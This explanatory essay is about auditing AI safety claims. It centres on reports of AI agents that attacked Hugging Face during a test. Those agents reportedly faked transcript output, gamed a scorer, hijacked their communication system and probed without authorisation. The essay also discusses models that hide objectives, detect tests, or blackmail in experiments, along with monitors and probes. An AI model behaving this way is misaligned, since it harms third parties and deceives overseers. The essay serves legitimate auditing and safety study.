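METR saw no clear case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have noticed. An auditor could reduce this risk by using models from several developers, as with AI graders. The auditor could also hide some known incidents among the transcripts and count how many each model found. That would give readers a measured error rate for the kinds of incident the auditor had thought to hide.

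### Two accounts of the same attack

OpenAI published its own report on the same day. METR had not seen it beforehand, and checking its claims was outside the agreement. In Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, the comparison of the two reports starts with their coverage: OpenAI describes the whole episode, while METR and Redwood concentrate on how the agents worked together. The reports also differ on some important points:

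| | METR and Redwood | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Main reason for the attack | To learn how the scorer worked | To find solutions to the test |
| Tampering with records | Faked output in at least 96 transcripts | No observed attempt affected the logs that graders or monitors see |
| Impossible tasks | About 30% to 40%, by the test creators' estimate | No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) |
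| Origins in training | Outside the agreement | Cheating and unauthorised probing increased during training |
| Earlier warnings | Mostly outside the agreement | Staff let the test continue after an alert on 27 June |

The disagreement about motive matters because it affects what OpenAI should do to make another attack less likely. Keeping solutions out of the agents' reach would help if they wanted solutions, but much less if they wanted to fool a scorer. METR's explanation seems stronger, because the agents could already produce the answer to any task. But the two motives could overlap, since an agent might still have wanted somebody else's solution as a guide for faking a legitimate one.

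Both statements about tampering could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use a different log from the transcripts OpenAI gave METR. But METR guessed that a scorer checking for cheating would have used transcripts like the ones METR received. Outsiders would need to see how OpenAI stores its records to settle this.

OpenAI describes its own mistakes more frankly than METR's remit allowed METR to. After the June alert, responders linked the activity to agents using an improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the system they were using to communicate. It rebuilt the system, and testing resumed on 7 July, before the leaders responsible for handling incidents had grasped the importance of the message board.

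Under the agreement, outsiders were to study the motives of AI agents, which are hard to establish even with a full transcript. It is odd that the company was left to establish who saw an alert, what they decided and who approved the restart, since an auditor could find this out by reading a few documents and interviewing a few people.

### The argument against behavioural tests

METR was investigating something that had already happened. Safety claims are often about things that have not happened and that nobody wants to happen. Seth and Sankarapu argue that behavioural tests, which examine what a model does, cannot support some of the most important of these claims. Their argument has four steps:

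1. Laws and official guidelines increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, shows no early signs of escaping human control and has only limited power to cause a catastrophe.
2. A behavioural test records only what the model did in the test.
3. A model that hides an objective during the test can leave exactly the same record as a model that has no such objective.
4. The record therefore can't show which of the two models the auditor tested.

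The third step resembles Zhao's proof about agent logs, in which two different histories leave the same log. More tests of the same kind don't help, because a model that hides its objective in every test gives the same result each time.

The first step of the argument is the weakest. Seth and Sankarapu reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and similar texts, but checked only four against the original legal wording. They also concede that a company may satisfy a law with its own documents and statements about itself. A developer can comply with California's SB 53 without proving that its model has no hidden objectives. The argument is more convincing as a warning about how people interpret compliance. A customer who hears that a model has passed its legally required checks may well assume that someone has ruled out hidden objectives.

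Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't repeat the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence doesn't support inferring the claim from the test. A fragile claim may still be true. By this definition, METR's findings about the Hugging Face attack are fragile too, because other researchers have neither the transcripts nor the model.

They accept behavioural tests for many other purposes. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, or establish an upper limit on how biased or error-prone it is. It could also settle whether the chatbot gives a crisis line often enough. They object to using these tests to show that something hidden is absent.

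Critics of this view point to aviation and medicine, where regulators accept aircraft and devices after tests that leave some risk. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers understand fairly well how those products fail, and that physics and chemistry limit the conditions they will face. The Hugging Face attack supports this reply. OpenAI describes it as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation, so no tester could have used past records to estimate how often such attacks occur.

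### What 3,000 clean trials show

Even a model that hides nothing may have failures too rare for a test to find. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that a clean test leaves plausible, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

With 3,000 clean trials, an auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If it were higher, a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. For a product with ten million conversations, the remaining uncertainty is considerable:

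| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures in ten million conversations at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | About 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | About 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | About 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | About 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. But a model that fails once in 10,000 conversations has about a 74% chance of passing all 3,000 trials. An attacker could automatically send it 30,000 varied prompts and have about a 95% chance of at least one success.

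The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the auditor wrote 30 scenarios and reworded each one 100 times, and the model always handled every version of a scenario in the same way. The auditor would have 3,000 clean replies but, in effect, only 30 trials, so the upper limit on the failure rate would be nearly 1 in 10.

Most importantly, the limit applies only to conditions like those in the test. OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face attack to an unusual combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. Tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of the test, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An auditor who tested the agents one at a time on solvable tasks could have run a million trials without a failure and still learned very little about what 1,200 of them would do together on impossible tasks.

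Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that moving from a model to a larger system adds sources of variation to the results, and moving to several agents adds more. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research also said it is very difficult to make a test's results informative beyond its particular settings.

### Models that recognise a test

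A test also stops resembling ordinary use if the model detects that it is being tested. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which models from several developers had goals that conflicted with their employer's. Some resorted to blackmail or leaked information, and the models also distinguished test settings from real use. According to NPR, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has warned that models are becoming so aware of their situation that researchers are losing the ability to see how models act when they think nobody is watching.

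Selsam's warning deserves attention because he works for a leading developer, but it isn't a measurement. A measured rate of test recognition would also be hard to interpret without knowing how recognition changes the model's behaviour. Suppose a model recognises 2,700 of 3,000 trials as tests and behaves perfectly in those. Only the other 300 are evidence about its unobserved behaviour, so the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100. If the model recognises all 3,000, the trials set no upper limit.

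Auditors can look for mentions of testing in a model's written reasoning, but a model may detect a test without mentioning it. They can also make tests more realistic or replay real conversations, though a capable model may detect small differences from real use.

Recognising a test may make a model behave better or worse. The agents in the Hugging Face attack had instructions for a cybersecurity exam and wrote at length about how the scorer might work. Recognising the exam seems to have made them behave worse, because they were trying to get a passing score. They were also wrong about the scorer, so OpenAI was measuring their response to an exam it wasn't giving. The real failure rate may therefore be higher or lower than the one an auditor measures, depending on what the model thinks the examiner wants.

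### Looking at reasoning, training and internals

If behaviour alone can't settle a claim, auditors can ask for other evidence. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an early example. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, METR had an AI system review the model's reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be hiding its abilities, and caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which increased METR's confidence that its results weren't misleading, but meant that the outside examination relied partly on the developer's word.

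Training records may reveal a problem earlier. After the attack, OpenAI reviewed the agents' reasoning from past training runs and found that cheating had become more common during training. In one run, significant unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply. An auditor with the same records could have seen these trends before the attack, if it had thought to look for them. OpenAI acknowledges that hindsight helped its own search.

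Researchers can also examine a model's internal computations. A linear probe is a simple statistical test for a pattern in the numbers inside a model, such as one that accompanies deception. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive replies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

Those figures are less impressive when deception is rare. If 100 of a million replies are deceptive, the probe would catch at least 95 of them but also flag about 10,000 honest replies, so only about one alarm in 100 would be correct. That is still helpful for choosing which replies people should read, but it would not be enough to declare a model honest, especially since a probe that works on known kinds of deception may miss a new kind.

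Seth and Sankarapu want auditors to combine three kinds of internal evidence. The auditors would use a probe to look for a pattern associated with a behaviour, change parts of the model's computation to see whether the behaviour changes, and compare the model before and after its safety training. Someone other than the developer would set the minimum results in advance, and the auditor would publish the outcome even if the check failed. Seth and Sankarapu think much of this is feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion weights, but not yet for the largest ones.

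They take seriously the objection that this could replace one kind of false confidence with another, because a developer might train a model to pass the probe without making it safer. They also say they would revise their argument if evaluators began routinely catching hidden objectives before release without looking inside the model.

Mallen told NPR that researchers have fairly strong evidence against one kind of hidden objective: current AI systems don't seem to cheat on tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals. This is good news, but it applies only to present systems and might not hold for the next model.

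### Continuous checks and narrower claims

An auditor can learn more by continuing to check a product after its release. Real conversations include situations that testers never imagined, and if three million of them contain no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate falls to about 1 in a million. However, the auditor needs a way to recognise failures among that many conversations, and any failure will have affected a real person before the auditor finds it. Continuous checks therefore work best for common, limited harms, and are least useful against a harm that would be catastrophic the first time it happened.

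For more dangerous uses, an auditor can examine whether the company would contain a model that tried to do harm, without having to determine the model's goals. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also reports that, in preliminary experiments, the instructions and software it uses in a commercial product cut the agents' tendency to attack other systems by more than 99%.

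OpenAI made both claims after it knew what the attack looked like. An outside auditor could test the monitor more fairly by staging incidents that OpenAI hasn't seen, including some in which agents communicate in unfamiliar ways. The auditor could then report, for example, that the monitor caught 46 of 50 staged incidents. That claim is much narrower than "our models are safe", but another auditor could repeat the test.

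An auditor should also check what people do after an alert, because the June alert worked and the test continued anyway. OpenAI says it now expects its teams to pause the activity if they receive one of the most severe alerts and can't show within 30 minutes that it is false. An auditor could trigger practice alerts at night, time the response, and compare the results with the log of real alerts. This wouldn't prove that a model is harmless, but it would test one of the safeguards that failed in July, without requiring anyone to interpret a model's motives.

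After the break-in, METR asked AI companies to log their agents' misbehaviour systematically and to investigate the most serious cases in more depth, according to The Decoder. METR would like independent researchers to do those investigations, or at least review them. With such a log, auditors could choose which incidents to examine. OpenAI itself set the dates in scope, and the later attack on its own systems fell outside them.

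### When reassurance does harm

A limited examination can make people less safe if they treat it as a full one. Mother Jones describes the investigation of the Hugging Face attack as incomplete and makes a similar complaint about OpenAI's four later agreements with outside assessors. It objects to calling an examination independent when the company has so much say over what the examiners investigate.

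METR provides some support for this concern. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR says that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. It also admits that knowing a report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected its judgement during drafting and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions, and it deserves credit for disclosing a pressure that readers couldn't otherwise have seen.

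A clean audit can give false reassurance if the audit was unlikely to find a fault. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden fault, and an audit would find such a fault half the time. A clean result lowers the chance to about 5.3%. If the audit would find just one such fault in ten, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 9.1%.

Suppose a customer drops a planned safeguard that would have prevented three-quarters of the harm from such a fault, because the better of these two audits was clean. With the safeguard and no audit, the expected harm would have been 10% × 1/4, or 2.5% of the full amount. With the clean audit and no safeguard, it is 5.3%. The audit gave the customer accurate information, but the expected harm more than doubled because the customer overreacted to it.

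Auditors can help prevent this by measuring how often they find faults. Seth and Sankarapu cite an exercise in which one team hid an objective in a model and other teams tried to find it. Teams with interpretability tools did considerably better than a team without access to the data. An auditor that regularly took part in such exercises could tell customers that it had found, say, six of the last ten planted objectives. This would probably overestimate its success with objectives that arise by accident, which may be harder to find. A customer could still use the figure to decide which safeguards to keep.

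Without a limited audit, the public usually has only the developer's own account. If METR and Redwood had refused OpenAI's terms, the public would have had only OpenAI's explanation of the agents' motives and its assurance about the logs. Even a narrow investigation can be useful when it contradicts the company on an important point. It is less useful when it finds nothing, because readers then need to know how hard the auditor looked.

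NPR reports that several evaluators have adopted AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for evaluations with questions about access and conflicts of interest. When the nonprofit SecureBio tested OpenAI's Astra model, it disclosed that it received only four of the five business days the company had agreed to. According to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio also disclosed that it had reduced the scope of its work.

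These details should appear next to the verdict, because few people read an appendix. For the invented chatbot, the auditor could write: "The chatbot gave a crisis line in 98.6% of 1,000 conversations sampled from March, and met version 1.2 of the standard. We did not examine what it wrote afterwards."
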